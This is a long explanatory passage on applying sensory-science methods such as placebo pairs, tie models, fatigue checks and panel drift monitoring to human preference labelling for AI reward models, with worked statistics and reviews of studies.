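Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans. *Biases in paired preference tests* (Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar gap for identical grapefruit juices, with 24% of Americans and 9% of Japanese stating no preference. In an annotation project across many countries, tie rates could therefore differ between groups of annotators even if the responses were equally close.

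One explanation is that the question creates pressure. People asked which of two samples they prefer may assume that the samples differ and that a good participant would notice. Sensory scientists call such unspoken cues hidden demand characteristics. But a wish to please the experimenter doesn't explain everything. When Jeon and colleagues offered two "no preference" options, among Koreans only those who answered anonymously used them significantly less than Americans did, even though anonymity should have reduced the pressure to be polite.

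Some preferences may also be real, because two chips from the same bag can differ in salt or crispness. Position is another possible cause, but Hasegawa and colleagues found no clear tendency to choose the first juice.

### Comparing a real pair with an identical pair

If 70% of people name a favourite between identical samples, a company learns little from 75% naming one between two different products unless it compares the two results. *Be your own placebo* (Alfaro-Rodriguez, Angulo and O'Mahony, 2007) proposed a double test, in which each person judges a target pair of different samples and a placebo pair of identical ones.

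In a hypothetical version with separate groups, the brewery gives 100 drinkers two glasses of its old beer and another 100 one glass of the old beer and one of the new. For simplicity, the new beer is always on the left.

| | Prefer left glass | No preference | Prefer right glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pair (old and old) | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Target pair (new and old) | 45 | 25 | 30 |

The new beer beat the old one by 45 to 30. To find out whether this differs from the answers to the identical pair by more than chance, the brewery can use a chi-squared test. If both groups had the same tendencies, the best estimate for each column would be its average: 40, 27.5 and 32.5. The test squares each count's distance from that average, divides by the average and adds up the results. Both counts in a column are equally far from the average, so

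χ² = 2 × 5²/40 + 2 × 2.5²/27.5 + 2 × 2.5²/32.5 = 1.25 + 0.45 + 0.38 ≈ 2.1

With three possible answers and two groups, the test has 2 degrees of freedom, and the probability of getting a value at least this large by chance is e^(−2.1/2), or about 0.35. The brewery therefore has no good evidence of a preference, although 75% of the drinkers stated one. With the same percentages and 300 people in each group, χ² would be about 6.3 and the probability about 0.04. If the same people judged both pairs, the brewery would need a test that accounts for the link between each person's two answers.

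Instead of testing an identical pair, a company might want to use a published figure for its type of product, known as an identicality norm. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, warn that a test proposed for this purpose gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. In the beer example, if the brewery treats 35/30/35 as exact instead of as an estimate from 100 people, χ² doubles to about 4.4. With groups of this size, that mistake raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 22%, compared with about 6% if the norm came from 2,000 people. Christensen and colleagues compared five chi-squared tests and identified two that work well with the sample sizes researchers usually have. Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*,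 use both kinds of pair to estimate the response bias as well as the size of the preference.

The comparison can also reveal a disagreement that an even split would hide. Suppose the target pair had come out at 45/10/45. Neither beer wins, but far fewer people report no preference than with the identical pair (χ² = 12.5, probability about 0.002). The drinkers probably form two groups with opposite tastes. The Bradley-Terry model would give the beers equal scores, as it would if nobody cared which they drank. A developer comparing brief responses with chatty ones could also mistake divided tastes for indifference if the form has no "no preference" option.

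*Paired preference tests and placebo placement* (2020) reports that more people choose "no preference" for the identical pair when they taste it after the target pair, which makes the comparison between the two pairs more sensitive. The effect was weaker for foods whose supposedly identical samples varied more. Exact copies of a text don't vary at all, so annotators might show the effect more clearly, although the study tested only food.

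### Removing people who state false preferences

A company can also use the identical pair to decide whose answers to keep. If someone prefers one of two identical juices, the company can discard their answer about the juices that differ. This is expensive because only about 20–35% of the sample tends to remain, according to *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, Rivera‐Quintero and colleagues, 2014). To finish with 100 people, a company would have to recruit between about 290 and 500.

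Xia and colleagues used unusual instructions and questions to reverse the pressure to choose, and kept 80–90% of the sample. In *Paired Preference Tests*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) lost fewer people when some answers referred to buying the product instead of liking it. They confirmed this with potato chips, milk and orange juice. A developer could try something similar by asking annotators whether they would mind which of the two responses they received.

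Fewer false preferences do not prove that the remaining answers are better, because instructions that encourage people to say "no preference" might also lead them to ignore a small preference they really have. Someone who always answers "no preference" will pass every identical pair, and someone who picks among the three answers at random will pass a single pair a third of the time.

Discarding most of the sample may not be necessary either. In Lam, King and colleagues' *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, 90 consumers compared two kinds of chips and two fruit drinks in three types of preference test. Even people who were consistent within one type of test gave inconsistent preferences across the others, yet the group preferred the saltier chips and the sweeter drink every time. They conclude that companies should combine people's answers when the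 differences between products are small. For most labelling projects, the identical pair is therefore more useful as a baseline for the whole group than as a reason to exclude individuals.

### A formula with room for ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model has no place for a tie. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson published an extension that does. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write it as

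P(A chosen) = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

where a and b are the strengths and ν sets how common ties are. Two equally strong responses tie with probability ν/(1 + ν). With ν at about 0.43, that is 30%, as with the potato chips.

| Strengths of A and B | A chosen | Tie | B chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 3 and 1 | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| 30 and 1 | 84% | 13% | 3% |

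In the second row, A wins three times as often as B, as their strengths imply. If a developer drops the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining comparisons, the same as in the basic model. So under Davidson's formula, dropping ties does not distort the score difference for a pair that many people have judged.

Dropping ties does discard information. Suppose 15% of annotators choose A, 80% call a tie and 5% choose B. Without the ties, A again wins 75% of the remaining votes, so the developer can't distinguish this pair from the one in the second row, where most people had a preference. The loss is greater when each pair has only one label. The reward model is then never trained on a pair marked as equal, and a winner picked almost at random counts the same as any other.

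A rival formula, published by Rao and Kupper in 1967, assumes that judges call a tie when the difference is too small for them to perceive. If annotators behave this way, dropping ties also exaggerates the score difference. With the same 30% tie rate for equal responses, a strength ratio of 3 to 1 would look like about 4 to 1.

Chen and colleagues tested both formulas in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For one task, they had a model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair.

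Adding the tied pairs to ordinary training, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the results worse. This supports the common practice of discarding near-ties, which Meta followed for its Llama 3 models. But a model trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs probabilities near 0 or 1 instead of near one half. In the best setting, it recognised 84% of clear pairs and 46% of tied pairs under Davidson's rule. A model trained on both kinds of pair with Davidson's formula recognised 80% of clear pairs and 68% of tied pairs, and its translations were about as good as those of a model trained without ties.

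The ties in this experiment came from an automatic score, not from people who said they had no preference. A separate reward model might also behave differently. Still, keeping ties takes little extra work if the form already collects them, and a developer can train one model with them and one without.

### What a tie between AI responses means

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three collections of votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where people compare chatbots, and found that roughly 30–40% were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together.

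Tang and colleagues think draws depend more on the question than on whether the two models are equally able. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. If someone asks for the capital of Peru, two models of very different ability will both answer Lima. They also found that ignoring draws when updating ratings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by about 0.5–3% on average, depending on the rating system.

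The gap between two models' ratings, by contrast, hardly affected how often they drew. Even in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps, draws were only 4–11% less likely. Davidson's formula also gives a small effect. In its table, moving from equal strengths to a ratio of 3 to 1 reduces the tie rate by only about a tenth. Closely matched models may well tie more often, but the effect is small and easy to miss among such varied prompts.

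In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) reports that ties do concentrate among closely matched models. Lee measures closeness by how far a model's share of wins is from 50%, while Tang and colleagues use the difference in ratings. Using different measures may explain part of their disagreement. Neither measure shows whether two particular responses were equally good.

Lee drops ties to calculate the smallest number of votes a comparison could need. If one model wins 56% of the votes that name a winner, a developer needs about 731 such votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If 30% of all votes are ties, the developer needs to collect about 1,040 in total. Reporting only the 56% also overstates the better model's lead, since its share falls to 54.2% when each tie counts as half a win.

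Tang and colleagues' advice to ignore draws applies to ranking chatbots, and developers should test it before extending it to reward models. A draw on an easy question provides little evidence about which chatbot is better, but a reward model can learn from it that the annotator didn't care about the differences between two correct answers, such as an extra sentence of greeting.

Annotators may also call a tie because both responses are bad, because they lack the knowledge to choose or because they want to finish quickly. A form could offer separate answers for "equally good", "equally bad" and "I can't judge". The potato chip results suggest that this would raise the total number of ties, so a developer should choose the options before labelling starts and not change them. Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" preserve more detail, but annotators may not use the weaker grades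 consistently.

### Making an identical pair out of text

Unlike a taster with two glasses of the same beer, an annotator can see at a glance that two short responses match word for word. Identical pairs therefore work better as a check on attention than as a measure of how people respond to close pairs. If the form offers "no preference" and someone calls one of two identical responses "much better", that person probably didn't read them both. The check fails with forced choice because even a careful annotator has to pick one.

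Rewording or reformatting one of the copies would disguise it, but the pair would no longer be identical. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated 90 pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, first for overall similarity, then separately for similarity of meaning and form. Each pair received three ratings. Meaning affected overall similarity most, but form still had an effect after the researchers controlled for meaning. Ratings of form depended most clearly on whether the responses used lists. An annotator who chooses the bulleted version of an otherwise identical answer may really prefer bullets.

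A closer equivalent of the second glass of beer is a second response from the same model to the same prompt. One of the two may be better, but over many pairs neither set of responses has an advantage. A developer comparing an old model with a new one could mix in pairs where both responses come from the old model. The share of ties in those pairs shows how often annotators pick a winner when the models don't differ. If each label comes from a different annotator, the developer can use a chi-squared test, as in the beer example, to compare these results with those from the old-versus-new pairs.

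### Annotators who explain choices they did not make

Some developers ask annotators to write down why they chose a response, partly to check that they chose with care. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people's reasons match their choices. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. After half of the choices, they saw a new page with a single response, described as the one they had picked, and were asked to explain why it was better. For four of the 20 pairs, it was the response they had rejected.

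Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 switched choices, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. One participant chose a response that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Psychologists call this choice blindness. Hall and colleagues had earlier found it in supermarket shoppers who chose between two jams or two teas. The researchers secretly switched the contents, then asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. Many did not notice the switch and gave reasons for preferring the product they had turned down.

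How often people notice a switch depends on the material. Wu cites an experiment with photographs of faces, where people detected 13% of switches at the time, and research on moral and political attitudes, where they detected 33–50%. Wu's participants may have had little reason to remember their choices. They were comparing unfamiliar text about questions they had not asked, and they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of their preferences were probably weak. They also could not look back at both responses while they explained their choices.

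People may also notice a switch and say nothing. Wu counted a switch as detected only if the person explicitly wrote in their explanation that the displayed response was not the one they had selected. Eleven people did this at least once. Nine others never objected but described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations referred to the content of the original choice but included no complaint about the page. A paid worker might well suspect a software error and not bother to report it, or worry that they could lose their payment if they complained. Wu also mentions a study of pupil size that found signs of unspoken detection. The 91% therefore measures how often people did not object, and the share who were truly unaware is probably lower.

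Wu, who also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, argues that the distinction doesn't matter to a developer because a silent annotator leaves the same bad label as an unaware one. That would be true if the software recorded the wrong choice, but it normally records what the annotator picked with both responses on the screen. Wu's experiment therefore does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong.

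It does show that a plausible explanation is weak evidence for the label it accompanies. The explanations for unreported switches were indistinguishable from the others in length and writing time. Whether the writers had missed the switch or were just being cooperative, a reviewer who read only the displayed response and the explanation would often have approved both.

Developers can still use written reasons to catch an annotator who pastes the same sentence every time and to learn what people notice. The reasons are more useful as a check when they contain something a reviewer can verify. "It is more accurate" would fit almost any response, but "B gives sixteen minutes for a soft yolk" points to an error the reviewer can confirm. The developer should record the choice first and keep both responses visible while the annotator writes. The developer has to show the pair again later to find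 out whether the preference itself is stable.

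## Limiting fatigue and catching drift

An annotator who sees the same pair twice may choose differently because the preference was weak, because they were tired, or because their standards changed in between. Food laboratories keep sessions short to limit fatigue, the decline in the quality of judgement within a session. Short sessions do not prevent drift, which is a gradual change, over days or weeks, in the standard that a judge or panel applies. To detect drift, laboratories also retest their judges on samples whose results they already know.

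### Adaptation, tiredness and boredom

People who put on fragrance in the morning usually stop noticing it within minutes, although their colleagues can still smell it. This is sensory adaptation, a weakening response to a constant stimulus. It mainly affects that smell and similar ones, so the wearer can still smell coffee, and it wears off in fresh air. Tiredness affects a judge's work on every sample and takes longer to pass. A bored judge could still do the task well but has stopped trying.

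A laboratory can often distinguish adaptation from the other two. If a judge can no longer tell two rose scents apart but can still tell two lemon scents apart, the nose has probably adapted to rose. If the judge can't tell either pair apart, a rest or a more varied task is more likely to help than fresh air.

Laboratories that measure odours from farms and factories both use adaptation and try to limit it. According to Scentroid's *Panellist screening*, an equipment maker's summary of the European rules, assessors sit in the test room for 15 minutes before they start, to get used to its smell. They then take short sniffs. *Individual characteristics, including olfactory efficiency, age, body mass index, smoking*, a Polish study of women's sense of smell and food preferences, gave participants each odour for 2.2 seconds, with clean air in between, and a 15-minute break before the next kind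 of test.

Annotators do not adapt in this sense, because words on a screen are just as legible after hours of reading. Annotators can tire of a stock phrase, but a few minutes of fresh air will not reverse that. Tiredness and boredom affect annotators as much as tasters, and probably more in projects that let people work until they have to sleep.

### How much to serve at one sitting

Bradley wrote in 1953 that the number of samples a judge can taste in one sitting is usually "limited sharply". He argued that scoring also requires at least two reference samples, which leaves room for fewer test samples. The International Olive Council, which sets the tasting method for olive oil, recommends at most four oils per session and three sessions a day, at least 15 minutes apart. Tasters chew a slice of apple and rinse with water between oils.

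A brewery comparing seven beers can use an incomplete block design, in which each judge tastes only some of them, perhaps three.

| Judge | Beers tasted |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D |
| 2 | B, C, E |
| 3 | C, D, F |
| 4 | D, E, G |
| 5 | E, F, A |
| 6 | F, G, B |
| 7 | G, A, C |

Each of the seven beers appears three times, and every pair appears together in exactly one judge's set. Bradley considered such designs particularly appropriate for tasting. Each judge tastes less and has to keep a steady standard for only three beers instead of seven.

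The design loses some precision. If the first judge scores everything generously, A, B and D all get higher scores, so the brewery can learn only from the differences within each judge's set. For the same number of tastings, these differences give 7/9, or about 78%, of the information that the brewery would get if judges could taste all seven beers without becoming less accurate. The smaller sets are therefore worthwhile if they reduce the random variance in the scores by more than 22%.

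Preference labelling already uses incomplete blocks, since each pair is a block of two and no annotator judges every pair, but developers can still schedule the pairs badly. If annotators label all the coding pairs on Monday morning and all the medical pairs on Friday evening, the medical labels may be worse because the annotators were tired, and the developer may conclude that medical questions are harder to judge. Spreading each topic's pairs at random across annotators, sessions and weeks prevents this confusion.

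### Do annotators get worse during a session?

To check for fatigue, a laboratory has to give judges equally hard discrimination tests early and late in a session and compare the number of correct answers, because a falling score is not enough to show it. Yoon and colleagues' ramen scores fell late in the session, but they measured liking and do not show whether the women had become worse at telling products apart.

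*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked the quality of preference labels over long sessions in three groups of five annotators, who judged responses side by side. Its measure of quality fell by 0.08 an hour in the group that simply picked a winner, 0.06 in the group that used a five-point scale, and 0.03 in the group that used the researchers' own method. In groups this small, one annotator who tired quickly could account for much of the difference, so this is weak evidence for any particular labeling format.

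Better evidence from an earlier period suggests the opposite. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) analysed three large collections of short tasks from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, in which workers described images, answered questions or checked whether something was true. The accuracy of workers who completed many tasks stayed steady, although the researchers had expected it to fall. Workers' accuracy on their first few tasks strongly predicted their long-run accuracy.

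This result is encouraging for projects with short, checkable tasks, but it may not extend to reading two long answers about tax law. The workers could also stop whenever they liked, so those who were getting careless may have left before doing enough to count as long-term workers. An annotator with a weekly quota is less free to leave.

A developer can measure fatigue on its own project by hiding pairs with a planted flaw at random points in each session. If annotators catch the flaw 90% of the time in the first hour and 80% in the fourth, the developer needs about 200 flawed pairs from each of those hours to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. That is a lot for one annotator but manageable for a team. The developer could then use the result to choose between a two-hour and a four-hour session limit instead of guessing.

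### The rater state hypothesis

Strain may also change what annotators prefer. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that people who work under lasting stress, for example from reading many messages about abuse or self-harm, may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They include a plan for testing this hypothesis but present no direct evidence from people who label preferences.

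Their argument is about averages. If fatigue makes annotators choose at random, collecting more labels reduces the harm. If stress pushes many annotators in the same direction, more labels do not help. Suppose a fraction f of the labels comes from people in a stressed state, and that state raises their probability of choosing the comforting response by δ. The overall share of choices for that response then rises by

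f × δ

With 20% of the labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, the share rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. A reward model that should score the two responses equally would learn a difference of ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. This difference is small for one pair, but training the chatbot against the score could magnify it if it recurred across thousands of emotional conversations.

Shared working conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their judgements have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the usual formula from survey research gives

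1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

so their labels are only as precise as those of about 48 independent people. All these values are illustrations, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference annotators.

The evidence for stress comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. They often work for the same kinds of suppliers as preference annotators, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that public sources do not show whether preference annotators work under the same conditions.

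Their audit would test whether annotators increasingly prefer validating responses as they read more distressing material. Only a developer with annotator IDs and timestamps can check this, by calculating the share of sensitive prompts in each annotator's recent work. The hypothesis would lose support if choices stayed stable after the developer accounted for changes in topic, model version and instructions. The developer should also assign the distressing prompts at random, since annotators who volunteer for them may have had different preferences from the start.

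### Three checks on a trained judge

A laboratory needs a way to notice when a judge's standards change, whatever the cause. Laboratories that follow ISO 11132, an international standard for monitoring trained descriptive panels, check whether each judge can tell samples apart, rates the same sample similarly on repeat tastings, and agrees with the rest of the panel. A judge can do well on any one of these checks and still be useless. In an invented example, four judges rate the bitterness of three beers from 0 to 10, tasting each beer twice.

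| | Mild beer | Medium beer | Bitter beer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 3, 3 | 6, 5 | 9, 9 | None |
| Judge 2 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | Cannot tell the beers apart |
| Judge 3 | 9, 9 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | Disagrees with the panel |
| Judge 4 | 2, 7 | 8, 4 | 5, 9 | Cannot repeat the ratings |

Judge 2's scores are perfectly repeatable only because the judge gives every sample a 6. Judge 3 is sensitive and consistent but has probably read the scale backwards, which a short conversation can fix. Judge 4 needs more training or a different role.

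Laboratories often combine the first two checks by dividing the variance between samples by the variance between repeats. This ratio is about 109 for judge 1 and about 0.3 for judge 4. Random ratings typically give a ratio near 1, so judge 4's ratings provide no evidence that the judge could tell the beers apart.

The same checks can work for annotators. Pairs in which one response has a planted flaw test whether annotators can tell a good response from a bad one. Hidden repeats, which are pairs shown again without notice, test whether they repeat their choices. The software should swap the two responses the second time, because an annotator who always clicks on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent. Agreement with other annotators is a fair test only of analytic judgements.

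### Rechecking noses against one chemical

Odour laboratories show how to hold judges to a fixed standard for years. When neighbours complain about a pig farm, a laboratory may collect air from the farm and dilute it with clean air until people cannot smell it. It then presents increasingly strong mixtures until panel members press a button to report an odour. *Probabilistic Approach for Assessing the Occupational Risk of Olfactometric Examiners* explains that the result is how many times the sample must be diluted before people can only just detect it. If the sample needs a thousandfold dilution, the air contains 1,000 European odour units per cubic metre.

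If every assessor became twice as sensitive, the farm would appear to smell twice as strong, and its owner might have to pay for new filters. The European standard, EN 13725, therefore requires assessors to be tested with a reference gas, n-butanol. The concentration at which an assessor detects it must average between 20 and 80 parts per billion and be consistent across tests.

The consistency rule, which *Determination of Odor Intensity of Binary Gas Mixtures Using Perceptual Models* also used to select its panel, is

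10^s ≤ 2.3

where s is the standard deviation of the assessor's results, in this case the base-10 logarithms of the thresholds. Logarithms make sense here because twice as sensitive and half as sensitive then count as equal departures. The next table applies the rule to two invented assessors. It uses four thresholds each to keep the arithmetic short, although laboratories collect many more.

| | Thresholds (parts per billion) | Average | 10^s | Result |
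|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | 25, 40, 40, 64 | 40 | 1.5 | Accept |
| Assessor 2 | 10, 40, 40, 160 | 40 | 3.1 | Reject |

Both assessors have the same average (a geometric mean, to match the logarithms), and it is well within the permitted range. Only the repeated measurements show that the second assessor's sense of smell is unreliable.

Testing on several days matters because a person's sensitivity varies. For *Key Odorants from Pig Production Based on Improved Measurements of Odor Threshold*, researchers tested 18 people on three days, with at least one day in between, took 24 to 30 n-butanol thresholds from each person, and kept eight people. The laboratory then keeps testing its assessors with the same gas and applies the limits to their recent results, so it drops people who lose sensitivity. Scentroid adds that an assessor with a cold or an allergy should not take part.

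Assessors who perform well with n-butanol may not perform as well with other odours. *The bombshell that Mr Antonsson and his collaborators have just dropped*, an article on the odour website Olores, describes an analysis of results from 78 laboratories that casts doubt on n-butanol as the reference. People who are equally sensitive to n-butanol can differ widely in their sensitivity to other odours. Some German laboratories choose different assessors for different odours. This makes each laboratory's results more consistent but increases the differences between laboratories, because they no longer draw their assessors at random.

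The check on individual assessors is useful, but it does not make the whole method precise. *Scents in the stack* describes six trials between laboratories. Even for n-butanol, the reference gas, the spread in results implies that two laboratories' measurements of the same sample would be within a factor of about four of each other 95% of the time.

This is a reason not to rely on one convenient set of test questions for annotators. A reference set about recipes can reveal that an annotator has become careless in general, but it may miss a change in how they judge medical answers, so the set needs examples from each subject that matters to the developer. Such a set is also unsuitable for measuring liking. EN 13725 leaves out pleasantness and annoyance, according to iTeh's catalogue entry for the standard, *Stationary source emissions*. The laboratory therefore measures how far the farm's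 air needs diluting, not how much the neighbours mind it.

### Panels that decide a legal grade

An olive oil panel has more at stake, because its verdict helps decide what a producer may print on the bottle. Eight to twelve trained tasters mark the strength of each defect, such as rancid or musty, and of fruitiness on a ten-centimetre line. The panel leader takes the median, the middle value, for each attribute. An extra virgin oil must have a median of zero for every defect and above zero for fruitiness, and it must pass chemical tests. A fruity oil whose strongest defect has a median of up to 3.5 is only virgin. An oil with a stronger defect is lampante, which producers must refine before selling it as food.

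A small change in how one taster marks can change an oil's grade. Suppose eight tasters mark the rancidity of an oil as 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2. The median is 0, and the oil can be extra virgin. If one of the five who marked 0 becomes slightly stricter and marks 1, the median rises to 0.5 and the oil drops a grade, even though the oil is the same.

The Olive Council's rules require each panel to taste reference oils every year, to check its results and bring the tasters' standards back into line. The Council also renews its recognition of panels each year, after they have tested the same samples as other panels. Comparing panels shows when all the members of one panel have drifted together, which that panel cannot detect on its own. In the European Union, a producer whose oil fails an official tasting can ask for two further assessments by other approved panels.

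AI developers can run such a comparison even more easily, since copies of a text are identical and cost nothing to send. A developer with two suppliers can give both the same hundred pairs each month. If the two groups' labels gradually diverge, at least one group has drifted, although the developer still has to find out which.

### Wine judges and hidden triplicates

Some tasting experts have far less supervision. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines in one flight, several times the olive oil limit for a sitting. The judges did not know that three of the glasses came from the same bottle.

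About 10% of the judges scored all three glasses within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Hodgson also found that wine quality alone accounted for the awards in only about half the panels.

The differences could come from tiredness, adaptation, the neighbouring wines or ordinary uncertainty, and the design does not separate these causes. They cannot come from taste changing slowly over months, because the three glasses were served in the same flight. A competition could test for fatigue by serving triplicates in flights of ten and of thirty and comparing the results.

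*How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009) proposes that an expert judge should score at least 0.7 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for what chance would produce. The measure penalises a jump from bronze to gold more than one from bronze to silver. Fewer than 30% of the judges reached 0.7, both in Hodgson's study and in one by Gawel and Godden.

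These judges had experience and reputations, and many people would have hired them on that basis. Only the hidden repeat glasses showed how much their scores varied. Repeating a pair checks annotators in the same way and takes just one extra label, but the interval has to be longer because annotators can remember a striking response and their earlier choice.

### The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

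Researchers have begun to look for the same kind of inconsistency in AI feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels do not record real preferences, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion. They reanalysed two public datasets: PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot responses on a scale up to 100, and PluriHarms, which has ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is.

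An analysis of the PRISM dataset found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot greeted them and offered help.

The researchers then examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical, and sorted them by likely cause.

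| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | The greeting |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| A problem with the task or with attention | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection cannot be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

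The categories are interpretations, since nobody asked the annotators why their scores had changed. The 44 cases also don't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. PRISM's participants often rated several models' responses side by side, so a plain greeting might get 100 next to three worse ones and 50 next to a charming one. This is Bradley's objection to scoring scales. A choice between two fixed responses avoids this problem.

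PluriHarms includes pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words, so it can be used to test whether wording affects ratings. The same annotator's ratings of the two prompts were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help making a nuclear reactor unsafe and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

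Inconsistent annotators also tended to rate prompts as less harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They infer that inconsistency is more than random noise and can bias the result.

The finding matters to anyone who filters annotators by consistency, but it does not show that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates every dubious prompt 100 will look very consistent, so removing inconsistent people may favour strict annotators over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer cannot screen out inconsistent annotators with a questionnaire and has to repeat some items to find them.

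### Three days later

In a small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on stored memories of the participant. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Same response preferred after three days | Rate |
|---|---|---|
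| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

Participants had good reason to care about these answers, because they had asked the questions, and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. Even so, nearly a third of the preferences changed after three days. A fairly clear preference can produce a repeat rate as low as this 68%, which should not be read as the share of answers that are right. If someone prefers A on 80% of occasions and B on the other 20%, and ties are impossible, they will give the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

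The researchers considered the "slightly better" labels too inconsistent and tested their models only on pairs with a "much better" label. That is understandable, but the evidence that the "slightly better" labels are less consistent is weak. If both kinds of label were equally stable, a gap of 15 percentage points would still arise by chance about one time in six with 29 and 46 comparisons. The comparisons also came from only ten people. A developer should run a larger retest before discarding a third or more of its data.

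In the study of similarity between AI responses described earlier, Qiu and colleagues showed annotators some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. Annotators gave the same rating on the five-point scale in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. They also gave the highest rating to 46 of 48 pairs of identical responses, and a 4 to the other two. The annotators were evidently paying attention, so the variation probably came largely from difficulty choosing between neighbouring ratings.

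### When agreement falls from batch to batch

Repeats measure how stable one person is. Over a long project, the developer also needs to know whether the group is changing, which the usual summary figures may not show. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement over the whole project was 0.76 on a kappa scale, which by convention counts as excellent, but it fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh and last. Two students gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the last.

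The tweets did not seem to have become harder, since agreement was unrelated to their length or the clarity of their language. Working speed did not explain the fall in agreement either. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Their speed had levelled off by the time agreement fell most, between the fourth and fifth batches.

The researchers suspected that some students were labelling on autopilot, because the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because run length also depends on the mix of labels in a batch. In a random sequence, the average run length is 1 / (1 − Σp²), where p is each label's share. The mix in the final dataset gives about 1.6, but a batch that was 58% neutral, 30% negative and 12% positive would give about 1.8 even with careful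 annotators.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the longer gaps to tests and deadlines at the university. However, students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may have been sitting together and talking, even though the software hid their labels from one another. If they conferred in the early batches, the initial agreement of 0.92 was too high, and part of the decline is a return to independent work.

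Falling agreement is therefore a useful warning that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause. Agreement also won't fall if all the annotators change in the same way, for example if three annotators become stricter at the same rate.

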